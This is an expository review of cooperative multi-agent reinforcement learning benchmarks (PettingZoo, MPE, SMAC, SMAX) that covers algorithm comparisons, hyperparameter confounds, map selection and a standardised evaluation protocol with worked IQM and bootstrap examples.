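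*Pistonball* is the largest of the Butterfly games. Twenty pistons stand in a row under a ball and have to roll it to the left wall by moving up and down. By default, the ball starts at a random position with a random spin. Each piston sees an image of itself, its immediate neighbours and the space above them, so most pistons can't see the ball at any moment. All pistons receive the same reward at each step, which Farama Foundation's *Pistonball* page defines as the percentage of the starting distance that the ball covered in that step, minus 0.1. The percentages for a complete trip add up to 100, so a team that takes 60 steps scores 94.

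In *Cooperative Pong*, two differently shaped paddles keep a ball in play. In *Knights Archers Zombies*, knights and archers defend against approaching zombies and can die during the episode.

The Farama Foundation's *Butterfly* page describes these games as "currently very challenging to learn", which is hard to reconcile with the baselines that Terry and colleagues published. In those baselines, PPO with parameter sharing learned an optimal policy in *Pistonball* and *Cooperative Pong*, and did reasonably well, but not optimally, in *Knights Archers Zombies* and *Prospector*. The maintainers have since changed the games, so the results may not apply exactly to the current versions.

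Terry and colleagues designed *Prospector* to be very hard. It had two classes of agent with different goals, observations and actions, and rewards were rare. The maintainers removed it in September 2022. Five months earlier, they had removed *Prison*, which was very easy. Each agent paced up and down its own cell and never affected the others, so the task was useful only for debugging.

### How the MPE tasks work

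The Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE) are much smaller than any of these games, and researchers have used them widely. Agents are circles that move on a flat surface among fixed circles called landmarks. Agents and landmarks start at random positions, and by default an episode lasts 25 steps. An agent typically observes its own velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and other agents. In some tasks it can also broadcast a message.

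In *Simple Spread*, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread* page gives the two parts of the reward, which combine as

$$r_i = -\lambda\, C_i \;-\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{l}\min_j d(j,l)$$

where $C_i$ is the number of collisions agent $i$ is in, $d(j,l)$ is the distance from agent $j$ to landmark $l$, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 by default. Suppose the closest agents are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 away from the three landmarks, and agents A and B have just collided. A and B each receive $-0.5 - 0.6 = -1.1$, and C receives $-0.6$. The agents' rewards differ, so the default task is not strictly a Dec-POMDP, though it becomes one with $\lambda = 0$.

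Agent A would also receive $-1.1$ if nobody had collided and the distances added up to 2.2, even though the team would be covering the landmarks much less well. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026) for the MPE2 package acknowledge that reward does not show how effective a policy is, so the package now includes an option to record counts such as the number of landmarks covered.

By default, each agent in *Simple Spread* observes the positions of all agents and landmarks, and the only relevant information it lacks is the other agents' velocities. Each agent could work out the same assignment of agents to landmarks on its own, so memory and communication can add little. MPE2 can limit each agent's view to the nearest few agents or landmarks, but its maintainers note that agents can still generally solve the task by covering landmarks greedily.

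According to the Farama Foundation's page on *Simple Speaker Listener*, the speaker knows which landmark is the goal but cannot move, and the listener can move but cannot speak. The speaker sends one of three messages at each step. A listener that ignored them would pick the right landmark only a third of the time, so the team can do well only if the two agents develop a shared code. Despite its small size, the task requires one agent to act on what another knows, which a battle on a large SMAC map may not require.

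### Are the bundled tasks too easy?

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) wrote in *SMACv2* that the cooperative tasks in PettingZoo and OpenSpiel are all simple, with either deterministic dynamics or only a few agents.

This is a fair description of the MPE tasks, which have two or three agents by default, and of *Cooperative Pong*, which has two. *Pistonball* has 20 agents, but chance seems to matter only at the start, when the ball appears. *Pursuit* does not fit the description because it has eight agents and 30 evaders that move at random. PettingZoo's tasks also vary their starting positions more than SMAC's maps do.

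Despite these exceptions, the main point of Ellis and colleagues holds. They wanted a single environment to combine information that agents need from each other, complex dynamics, rich observations and more than a few agents, and none of the bundled tasks clearly does. Terry and colleagues listed as future work randomly generated environments, which would test whether agents can generalise.

In PettingZoo's defense, its bundled tasks are samples, and anyone can build harder ones on the same interface, as many people have. The Farama Foundation's *Third-Party Environments* page lists Google Research Football, a grid navigation test called POGEMA and a cooking game called CookingZoo, as well as versions of SMAC and SMACv2. HeMAC, a test for teams of unlike agents, also builds on PettingZoo. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis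 and colleagues (2025) connected all of PettingZoo's tasks to a descendant of PyMARL, so algorithms developed for SMAC can now train on them with little extra work.

This only partly answers the complaint about difficulty. The interface reduces the work of testing an algorithm on many tasks, but researchers can still choose easy ones. The maintainers also do not guarantee that third-party environments work as intended, so a harder task may contain errors like those in *Cleanup* and *pursuit*.

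## Head-to-head comparisons of algorithms

In most experiments on these testbeds, researchers train several algorithms on the same tasks and compare the final scores. Five such comparisons, published between 2019 and 2021, covered the main algorithms on SMAC. QMIX clearly outperformed simpler methods at first, but its lead shrank or disappeared once researchers put comparable effort into tuning those methods' settings, such as the learning rate.

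The earliest of the five comparisons appeared with SMAC itself. In the December 2019 version, Samvelyan and colleagues trained IQL, VDN, QMIX and COMA five times each on 14 maps, with 32 test battles every 10,000 steps. Averaged over the maps, the final median win rates were 65 per cent for QMIX, 53 for VDN, 31 for IQL and 18 for COMA. They also tested a hand-written rule that makes the whole team attack the nearest enemy until it dies, then move on to the next. The rule averaged 19 per cent, slightly more than COMA, but it ignores the limits on what agents can see.

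Nearly all of QMIX's lead over VDN comes from three maps: MMM2 (69 per cent against VDN's 1), 27m_vs_30m (49 against 0) and 2c_vs_64zg (58 against 21). On the other eleven maps, the average difference is about one percentage point.

Samvelyan and colleagues took COMA's low scores as a sign that off-policy value learning needs fewer samples than on-policy learning. Off-policy methods such as IQL, VDN and QMIX train repeatedly on past battles stored in a replay buffer. On-policy methods, which include COMA, IPPO and MAPPO, train only on battles fought by the current policy and then discard them. But COMA was the only on-policy method in the comparison, and IPPO and MAPPO soon did much better.

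### Independent learners catch up

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with five runs each. The algorithms were IQL, VDN, QMIX, COMA, IPPO, MAPPO, the off-policy actor-critic method MADDPG, and two simpler relatives of the PPO methods, IA2C, whose agents learn independently, and MAA2C, which has a centralised critic. The tasks were five SMAC maps, four MPE tasks, six small matrix games, seven Level-Based Foraging (LBF) tasks and three Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE) tasks. In LBF, agents on a grid gather food that may take several of them to lift. In RWARE, robots earn a reward only for delivering a shelf.

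"Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks" (Papoudakis et al., 2021) gave on-policy methods ten times as many steps as off-policy ones, 40 million against 4 million on SMAC, because on-policy methods need more samples but are not slower overall if the simulator is fast. This is defensible, but a reader who cares about how many battles each algorithm needs would want equal steps, which might change the ranking.

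MAPPO had the highest mean return on two of the five SMAC maps, 2s_vs_1sc and 3s5z. IA2C led on corridor, VDN on MMM2 and IQL on 3s_vs_5z. QMIX led on none, though on three maps it was not significantly behind the leader. IQL's return of 21.15 on 3s_vs_5z is above the nominal maximum of 20, so some of it must come from regrown enemy shields.

The algorithms' ranking changed again outside SMAC. On a warehouse task with four robots, MAPPO's return was 49 and IPPO's was 32, while VDN and QMIX both stayed below 1. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that value decomposition needs frequent rewards to learn how to divide them among the agents. In the MPE task Tag, QMIX had the highest return, 31 against 19 for MAPPO.

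All nine algorithms showed the same weakness in one of the matrix games. In each round, two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 10 if one picks the first action and the other the third, but receive a penalty if both pick the first or both pick the third. If both pick the middle action, they earn a safe 2. When the penalty was 25 or more, every algorithm ended with a return of about 50 over 25 rounds, the return from always choosing the safe action, while the best possible return was 250. While an agent's partner is still acting at random, the risky actions do badly on average, so both agents learn to avoid them. Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralisation.

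Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, found little sign of the trap on SMAC. They tested IPPO on 16 maps, and it beat QMIX on three of the hardest. After 10 million steps, IPPO's median win rate was 80 per cent on corridor, 60 per cent on 6h_vs_8z and 90 per cent on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. MAPPO's were 0, 9 and 80 per cent, according to figures they took from a concurrent manuscript. Yet IPPO did fall into the trap in a hunting game with a penalty for attacking alone. They concluded that the trap appears to be missing from these SMAC maps, possibly because agents in a battle can coordinate over many steps and don't have to make one perfectly matched choice. If so, a high win rate on a "super hard" map is no evidence that an algorithm can handle this kind of coordination.

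They also removed parts of IPPO to find the source of its strength. Without clipping, which limits each change to the policy and the critic, IPPO performed poorly on all six maps they tried. Lowering the learning rate instead did not restore performance, so clipping does more than slow learning down. They guess that clipping protects agents from sudden changes in their teammates' behaviour.

The comparison with QMIX is less clear-cut. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe their tuning as mild, but they chose IPPO's settings separately for each map, including the type of network, the number of past observations it received and the number of training passes over each batch. Some of IPPO's advantage may come from this tuning.

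Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, dealt with this problem by rebuilding QMIX and searching as many settings for it as for the PPO methods. They ran all the methods six times on 23 SMAC maps, for up to 10 million steps. MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX all won at least 90 per cent of battles on most maps, so only the harder ones separate them:

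| Map | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 89% | 88% | 76% |
| MMM2 | 91% | 87% | 88% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84% | 83% | 83% |
| corridor | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 70% | 39% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88% | 84% | 9% |

More than half of MAPPO's total advantage over QMIX comes from the last two maps. MAPPO also did less well against RODE, one of the strongest methods of the time. With the same number of training steps, it matched or beat RODE on 10 of 14 maps, but on MMM2 its win rate was 52 per cent against RODE's 90.

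MAPPO's 100 per cent on corridor is hard to reconcile with the 0 per cent that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had quoted a few months earlier. The critic's input may explain part of the difference. SMAC's global state leaves out details that matter to an individual agent, such as its identity and available actions. When Yu and colleagues gave the critic only this state, MAPPO did noticeably worse on difficult maps, and adding the agent's own observation fixed the problem. They did not rerun the earlier code, so this explanation is an inference.

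How often the algorithm reuses a batch of battles also affected the results. In single-agent control tasks, researchers commonly split each batch into 32 or 64 parts and go through it tens of times. When Yu and colleagues split the batch into just four parts, MAPPO failed on every map they selected. With no split, it did best on 22 of 23 maps. The usual single-agent settings would therefore have made PPO look unsuited to teams.

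IPPO and MAPPO differ only in the critic's input, and on SMAC they scored almost the same except on a few maps. In the card game Hanabi, both averaged about 24 points out of 25 with two players, but with five players MAPPO averaged 23.0 and IPPO 20.8. Giving the critic central information during training therefore seems to matter more in Hanabi, where players must reason about cards they cannot see, than in most SMAC battles.

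### Gains that came from the settings

The PPO comparisons showed that researchers had undervalued simple methods, which raises the question of whether more elaborate methods deserved their reputation. After 2018, several groups published variants of QMIX that loosen its monotonicity condition, which requires that the team value never fall when an individual value rises. Each group reported that its variant beat QMIX on SMAC.

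Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, read the code of these variants and found that the condition was not the only thing that had changed. LICA, which drops the condition completely, is the clearest example:

- QMIX used an optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes of the network's weights) called RMSProp. LICA used a newer one, Adam.
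- QMIX learned from one-step targets, as in the Q-learning formula. LICA's targets combined rewards over many steps.
- On 6h_vs_8z, QMIX's mixing network had about 41,000 parameters. LICA's critic had about 29.7 million, some 700 times as many.
- LICA's original experiments used 64 million samples, while 10 million is more usual.

If LICA scores higher than QMIX, any or all of these differences could be the cause. Readers credit the new idea with the gain because it is the one in the paper's title and introduction. This can happen without cheating, since researchers naturally spend weeks tuning their own method and then run the old one with its default settings.

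Hu and colleagues showed that changing settings alone could produce gains of this size. With several games running in parallel, changing QMIX's optimiser from RMSProp to Adam raised its win rate on corridor by 100 percentage points. On 6h_vs_8z, QMIX gained 38 points when agents phased out random actions over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000, but learning collapsed at a million steps. Tuning QMIX separately on each map raised its win rate from 0 to 93 per cent on 6h_vs_8z and from 3 to 93 per cent on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

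They then retrained QMIX and competing algorithms for 10 million samples each, in five runs, with similar network sizes and one set of settings per algorithm for all maps. The table compares these results with those Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2019.

| Map | VDN, 2019 | QMIX, 2019 | VDN, 2021 | QMIX, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 70% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 91% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
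| 2c_vs_64zg | 21% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| MMM2 | 1% | 69% | 96% | 100% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 0% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| corridor | 0% | 1% | 98% | 100% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 3% | 87% | 84% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2% | 2% | 43% | 75% |

The two sets of experiments used different versions of StarCraft II, so small differences between the years mean little. But the version change can't plausibly explain VDN's rise from 0 to 100 per cent on 27m_vs_30m. QMIX's average lead over VDN on these eight maps fell from 19 points to 4, and almost all of the remaining lead comes from 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

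None of the variants beat QMIX overall. Averaged over nine SMAC maps and a hunting task, QMIX scored 94.9 per cent, and the variants Qatten, QPLEX and WQMIX scored 92.7, 92.5 and 90.5. LICA did much worse. With five runs per algorithm, differences of two or three points are too small to rank the algorithms, but the results do rule out a large benefit on SMAC from loosening the monotonicity condition.

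Hu and colleagues also tested the monotonicity condition on its own, by building an actor-critic method that could run with or without it and changing nothing else. The version with the condition learned better on the SMAC maps they tested. They attribute this to SMAC's reward being easy to divide among agents, since each can be credited with the damage it does and a share of the bonus for winning. A network that can represent more complicated relationships would then have a larger space to search and gain nothing from it. If they are right, variants without the condition may still do better on tasks where agents' choices conflict, but SMAC is poorly suited to testing this.

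Their study also has weaknesses. They gave VDN and WQMIX the same settings as QMIX because the best values for the value-based methods were similar. Shrinking LICA's critic from 29.7 million parameters to 389,000 made the comparison more equal, but it may also have removed something LICA needs. They chose the settings on 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z and then included both maps in the final scores. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends tuning on one set of environments and comparing algorithms only on another. Papoudakis and colleagues also tuned on a map, 3s5z, and reported results on it.

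*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) compared independent Q-learning with a central learner that keeps one table of values for the whole team's joint actions. It found that the result could depend on a detail as small as how a learner chooses between actions it values equally. A learner that always takes the first such action explores differently from one that picks at random, regardless of whether learning is central.

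Some newer comparisons describe their tuning in much more detail. In *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a benchmark of team battles, a new setting replaced the old one only if it raised the average margin by more than 2 points and was better in at least two of three runs. No change to a PPO method met both conditions. For QMIX and a relative of VDN, multiplying all rewards by ten gave the largest improvement. But the final runs of 250 million steps continued only one run per method, usually the strongest from the search, so luck may still affect the ranking. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tuned IPPO, MAPPO and a third PPO method over the same grid of settings, with five runs for each combination.

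### Rankings on other cooperative tasks

SMAC teams fight an opponent, but many practical tasks, such as moving goods in a warehouse, have none. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether algorithms that had done well on SMAC and Google Research Football, a simulated soccer game, would also do well on such tasks. They trained each of 11 algorithms five times, for 5 million steps on PettingZoo's tasks, 40 million in the warehouse, and 40 or 100 million, depending on the task, in Overcooked, where two cooks prepare soup in a cramped kitchen.

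Four of the 11 algorithms give agents extra rewards for exploring. CDS rewards agents for behaving differently from each other, EOI rewards individuality, EMC rewards curiosity, and MASER sets intermediate goals. The table shows average returns for seven of the 11 algorithms on five of the tasks. The scales differ between columns.

| Algorithm | Pistonball | Cooperative Pong | Entombed Cooperative | Warehouse, 4 robots (hard) | Overcooked, Cramped Room |
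|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 992 | 200 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| QPLEX | 991 | 198 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 87 |
| MAPPO | 991 | 13 | 6.6 | 17.1 | 280 |
| MAA2C | 991 | 0 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 287 |
| CDS | 416 | 197 | 11.1 | 27.4 | 187 |
| EMC | 265 | 197 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| MASER | 989 | 104 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The SMAC rankings carried over only in part. EMC and MASER, which had done well on SMAC versions with rare rewards, scored zero in the kitchen and on the four-robot warehouse task in the table, where rewards are also rare. On a warehouse task with two robots, EMC earned a return of 1.7 against MAPPO's 2.9, while MASER again scored zero. Papadopoulos and colleagues think both methods did poorly because they use estimated values to decide what to explore, and these estimates are misleading when agents almost never receive a reward. MAPPO, MAA2C, QPLEX and CDS were the most consistent across all the tasks.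 Rankings also varied between PettingZoo tasks. CDS had the best score on *Entombed Cooperative* and one of the worst on *Pistonball*, and QMIX solved *Cooperative Pong* while MAPPO made little progress on it.

That last result also conflicts with the PettingZoo baselines, in which PPO with parameter sharing learned an optimal policy for *Cooperative Pong*. Among other differences in set-up, Papadopoulos and colleagues passed the game's images through ResNet18, a pretrained image-recognition network that they kept fixed, before giving them to the agents. On *Pistonball*, MAA2C scored 991 after five days of training with ResNet18, and 847 after 16 days when it had to learn to process the images itself.

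They also did little tuning. The newer algorithms kept the settings their inventors recommended for difficult tasks, and the older ones kept the software's defaults. They report that preliminary tests showed no significant differences. Given what Hu and colleagues found, though, EMC's failure in the kitchen environment could be due to the method or to settings chosen for StarCraft. The study does show that researchers can't expect a SMAC winner to win elsewhere with its settings unchanged, which is probably how a practitioner would use it.

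An algorithm can also rank first in a comparison where none of the methods has learned the task. In Overcooked's *Coordination Ring*, where the cooks have to carry soup around a ring-shaped room, the highest average return among the 11 algorithms was 0.13, compared with hundreds in the easier kitchens. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing methods including VDN, QMIX, MAPPO and IPPO with the best achievable result. The methods came close to it in series systems, which stop working if any component fails. When the systems had spare components, the agents often failed to cooperate, presumably because they had to settle which of them should act.

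### Budgets, causes and cooperation

These experiments are good at measuring which algorithm scores higher on given tasks, with given settings and a given amount of training. The amount of training matters as much as the tasks and settings. In the warehouse, MAA2C took an average of 9 hours to complete its 40 million steps, QMIX 46 hours and EMC 19 days. Given equal time instead, MAA2C could have trained for about five times as many steps as QMIX. Comparing algorithms at equal steps makes sense if experience is slow to collect, as with real robots, and comparing them at equal time makes sense if a fast simulator is available.

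The reason for a win is harder to establish, because two complete algorithms usually differ in many ways. Experiments that change one part at a time, such as removing IPPO's clipping or switching the monotonicity condition on and off, give much better evidence. Their results still hold only for the other settings used, because a larger replay buffer or a different optimiser might reverse the effect.

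A high score is also not evidence that the task required cooperation. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that independent learners do well in LBF and on small SMAC maps because each agent can earn a good return from its own observations, without much coordination. In LBF, for instance, an agent can often succeed by walking to the nearest food and trying to pick it up. This explanation is plausible, but the scores would look the same if the agents had learned an elaborate division of labour. IPPO's agents could learn one, since they share a network and train at the same time.

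*Coordination Matters* (2026) records how agents divide up tasks as well as what they achieve. It compares algorithms including IQL, VDN, QMIX, IPPO and MAPPO in an environment where agents must choose tasks and commit to them. It finds pairs of trained policies that achieve similar outcomes but coordinate differently, which final scores alone would not show.

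## Surveys of published evaluations and the protocol they led to

Few researchers can rerun every competing algorithm, so most people judge a new one by the paper that introduces it. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues examined how 75 published papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) ran and reported their tests. They found enough gaps and contradictions to doubt that the field was advancing as fast as its results suggested, and they proposed a standard evaluation procedure.

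### What the 75 papers reported

Gorsane and colleagues searched a preprint server for terms such as "multi-agent RL", followed up references, and ended the search on 8 April 2022. Their main sample contains 75 peer-reviewed papers, published between 2016 and 2022, that deal only with cooperative tasks. The sample is not exhaustive, but they aimed to cover every widely used algorithm.

They coded each paper by hand, noting the algorithms, environment and version, maps, training length, number of runs, and how the researchers averaged results and expressed uncertainty. They also merged different names for the same method, so "MADQN" in an early paper counts as IQL. Where a paper gave its results only as a graph, they read the final value from it to within 5 per cent.

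| Practice | Papers, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| States the length of training | 65 |
| States the number of training runs | 53 |
| Gives a measure of spread between runs | 49 |
| Tests on more than one environment | 38 |
| Publishes its code | 36 |
| States the number of test episodes | 26 |
| States how often testing took place | 20 |
| Uses a statistical test | 1 |

About a third of the papers that Gorsane and colleagues surveyed gave no measure of uncertainty, so readers can't tell whether a five-point lead is more than luck. Researchers typically did five training runs on SMAC, but had often done 10 to 20 on an earlier StarCraft test. Gorsane and colleagues suspect the number dropped because of the computation needed to run SMAC.

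Of the 75 papers, 37 used SMAC, and 13 of those used nothing else. Most tested on only a few of its maps, and half of the SMAC maps in the sample appeared in just one or two papers. The papers covered 150 algorithms, nearly three-quarters of which appeared in a single paper, so for most algorithms the sample contains no independent test. Encouragingly, ablation studies, which remove parts of an algorithm to see which ones matter, were rare in the early years but appeared in about 60 per cent of the 2021 papers.

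QMIX was the most popular algorithm, used in 35 papers, so Gorsane and colleagues could compare many reports of the same method on the same map, and the results varied widely. On MMM2, some of the variation came from the version of StarCraft II and the length of training, but papers that matched on every reported detail still gave different win rates. Gorsane and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to unreported details of the code or the testing procedure. Chance probably contributes too, since a handful of runs can differ greatly.

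### Choosing the maps

SMAC has no compulsory set of maps, so researchers can run many and publish only the ones where their algorithm does well. They can also do this unintentionally, for example by dropping a map on which nothing seems to work. To find out how much the choice of maps matters, Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 14-map comparison that Samvelyan and colleagues had published with SMAC.

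With all 14 maps, QMIX was the best algorithm and learned fastest, as in the original analysis. Gorsane and colleagues then kept six maps, a common number in the literature, with two easy, two medium and two hard. The hard maps were corridor and 6h_vs_8z, and the other four were 5m_vs_6m, bane_vs_bane, 3s_vs_5z and 2s_vs_1sc. On these six maps, VDN performed as well as QMIX and needed fewer samples.

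QMIX's lead disappeared because nearly all of it came from MMM2, 27m_vs_30m and 2c_vs_64zg, which the subset leaves out. Both algorithms won almost no battles on the two hard maps, so those maps could not show which was better.

Of the 3,003 ways to choose six maps out of 14, 462 (15 per cent) omit all three maps on which QMIX led, so a researcher who picked maps at random would sometimes get the same tie. The reanalysis is evidence that the choice of maps can change a conclusion, but it cannot show how often researchers have chosen maps to suit their results.

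### Scores with no room to rise

Gorsane and colleagues also recorded the best win rates reported each year on 14 popular maps. By 2021 most were at or close to 100 per cent, and only a few were still between 80 and 90.

Once scores are that high, they can no longer show which algorithm is better, a problem known as a ceiling effect. A team with a true win rate of 98 per cent will win all 32 battles of a standard test slightly more than half the time, and its score is then the same as that of a team that never loses. In the retuned comparison by Hu and colleagues, VDN and QMIX both reached 100 per cent on three of the eight harder maps. Those maps were too easy to tell the two algorithms apart, so the ties do not show that they are equally good.

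The best score reported each year is a maximum over many papers, so it tends to rise as more people try, even if the typical algorithm doesn't improve. Longer training also raises it. Gorsane and colleagues ask how far researchers have overfitted to SMAC, meaning they have tuned algorithms to its maps at the expense of other tasks. High SMAC scores aren't enough to tell, because an algorithm with general ability would get them too. Results on other tasks are better evidence, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found that several methods with leading SMAC scores did worse than standard baselines on those tasks.

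### The proposed protocol

Most of the procedure that Gorsane and colleagues recommend comes from single-agent learning. It has these steps:

1. Train every algorithm 10 times on each task, for 2 million time steps if it is off-policy and 20 million if it is on-policy.
2. Pause every 10,000 steps and play 32 test episodes. Record the mean return and any measure specific to the testbed, such as win rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval.
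3. Take the best joint policy from each training run and play 320 episodes with it. The mean return over these is the absolute return.
4. Rescale the absolute returns on each task to lie between 0 and 1.
5. Combine the tasks using the interquartile mean (IQM) with a bootstrap confidence interval.
6. Publish the settings, the code, the computing requirements and the raw results.

Most of the numbers in the protocol's first two steps were the ones used most often in the surveyed papers, but some of these choices were still rare. Only four of the 75 papers used 32 test episodes, and only four tested every 10,000 steps. Under the protocol, researchers should also use more than one environment, include the strongest published competitor, and tune all algorithms with the same computing budget.

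The extra episodes in step 3 matter because a run of 2 million steps includes 200 tests, and the best score among them is partly due to luck. If a team's true win rate stays at 50 per cent throughout, each test of 32 battles has a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the best test will typically show about 75 per cent. Playing 320 new battles removes this inflation and reduces the standard deviation to under 3 points.

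The rescaling in step 4 uses the lowest and highest returns that any of the compared algorithms obtained on the task:

$$\tilde{G} = \frac{G - G_{\min}}{G_{\max} - G_{\min}}$$

Rescaling the returns on each task so that the worst algorithm scores 0 and the best scores 1 puts tasks with different reward scales on an equal footing, but it makes scores depend on which algorithms are tested. If three algorithms earn returns of 18, 19 and 20, the middle one scores 0.5. Adding a weak baseline that earns 8 raises that score to 0.92. Rescaled scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same set of algorithms. On a map that every algorithm has nearly solved, rescaling also exaggerates tiny differences, turning returns of 19.8, 19.9 and 20 into 0, 0.5 and 1.

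### Averaging and uncertainty

The statistics in step 5 come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), which criticised single-agent researchers for comparing averages over a few runs as if they were exact. A mean over many tasks can depend heavily on one or two extreme scores. A median is less sensitive to extreme scores but ignores most of the data, so it varies more from one set of runs to the next. The IQM, a compromise between the two, is the average of the middle half of the scores.

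Suppose an algorithm has trained four times on each of two maps, with these rescaled scores:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Map A** | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| **Map B** | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

In order, the eight scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. A quarter of eight is two, so the two lowest and two highest drop out, and

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{0.40 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.90}{4} = 0.70$$

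The mean of all eight is 0.61 and the median is 0.75.

If the two worst runs had scored 0.35 each, the algorithm would be clearly more reliable, but the IQM would still be 0.70. If an algorithm failed completely on three maps out of 14, the IQM could discard all of those failures, since they make up only 21 per cent of its scores. The protocol therefore also calls for measures that use every score. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target, and it is 0.39 here if the target is 1. The performance profile gives the share of runs above each possible threshold. In the example, five of the eight runs score above 0.5. The probability of improvement estimates how likely a run of one algorithm is to beat a run of another on the same task.

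The bootstrap estimates how much the IQM would change if the researcher trained everything again. A computer draws four scores at random from map A's four, allowing repeats, and does the same for map B. One draw might give 0.70, 0.90, 0.90 and 1.00 for map A and 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40 for map B. The middle four are 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, so the IQM is 0.525. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and the confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results. The bootstrap is called stratified because every draw takes the same number of scores from each map, so a hard map can't turn up too often by chance.

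This kind of interval accounts for random variation between training runs, but not for the choice of maps. If a researcher chose six favourable maps, even a narrow interval would describe performance only on those six. More runs wouldn't fix this, so Gorsane and colleagues want the designers of each environment to set a compulsory minimum list of tasks.

### Cost, and fixed or generated maps

The most obvious objection to the protocol is the computing time it requires. At PyMARL's original speed, a run of 2 million steps on SMAC would take about 3.6 hours. Training four algorithms 10 times each on 14 maps would take 560 runs, or about 84 days on one graphics card, before any tuning. With five runs per algorithm on each map, it would take about 42 days.

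Gorsane and colleagues kept the default training time short partly for this reason, and argued that longer training is not always justified, using the easy map 2s3z as their example. But the high scores that Yu, Hu and their colleagues reported on harder maps came from runs of up to 10 million steps. At 2 million steps, several of the maps that could still distinguish between algorithms might show win rates near zero, which are as uninformative as win rates near 100%.

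Requiring everyone to use the same fixed maps stops researchers from choosing favourable ones, but it also leads them to tune to those maps and risk overfitting. The alternative is to generate new tasks, tune on some and test on others, as with training and test data elsewhere in machine learning. Gorsane and colleagues recommend doing this more, but they note the objection that generated tasks make results less precise and progress harder to track. They accept fixed sets as a reasonable choice for small, careful steps in algorithm design.

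A fixed set can be small. In single-agent learning, *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* found that overall results on Atari games changed dramatically with the choice of games. It also cites earlier work that used statistics to find sets of five or ten games on which algorithms rank in the same order as on the full collection. Doing the same for SMAC would reduce the compute needed for evaluation and stop researchers from choosing their own maps, though the set would go out of date as algorithms improved.

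### Faster simulators and built-in reporting

Running StarCraft II itself accounts for much of the computation, and it needs an ordinary processor and a lot of memory. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) moved both the environments and the learning onto the graphics card. Both are written in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for graphics cards, so thousands of copies of a game can run side by side.

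JaxMARL's speed gain comes almost entirely from running many copies of an environment at once. A single copy of the MPE task *Simple Spread* runs about 15 times slower in JaxMARL than in the original, but 10,000 copies together take 40 million steps per second, nearly 500 times the original's speed. PyMARL took an hour and ten minutes for one QMIX training run on an MPE task. Rutherford and colleagues completed 1,024 in 198 seconds, and at that speed ten runs take hardly longer than five.

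JaxMARL also contains SMAX, which imitates SMAC without the StarCraft engine. Its units are discs on a flat surface, and its list of scenarios has eight SMAC maps and three with random armies, modelled on SMACv2. Vectorised training on SMAX was 40,000 times faster than the equivalent on SMAC. But Rutherford and colleagues state that the two are different environments, and several changes could affect which algorithms do well:

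- Half of the reward is always for damage and half for winning. In SMAC the shares depend on the map, and on 27m_vs_30m a team that acts at random collects about 10 points out of 20.
- Agents can see the weapon cooldown of units within their sight range. SMAC leaves this out, so SMAX may demand less memory.
- There are no shields, Medivacs, Colossi or Banelings.
- The scripted opponent searches for the team and chases it, using only what its own units can see. SMAC's opponent walks to a fixed place and attacks whatever it meets on the way.

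Because the SMAX opponent has no hidden advantage, a team with an equal army could win half its battles by copying the opponent's rules. Rutherford and colleagues therefore treat a win rate below 50 per cent as a failure to learn, which gives scores a reference point that SMAC lacks.

They also found that MAPPO significantly outperformed IPPO on SMAX, whereas Yu and colleagues had found little difference between the two on most SMAC maps. Win rates on SMAX therefore can't stand in for win rates on SMAC, even on maps with the same name. SMAX also keeps SMAC's narrow focus, since winning there "reduces to unit micromanagement", as *MARL-BattleGrounds* puts it.

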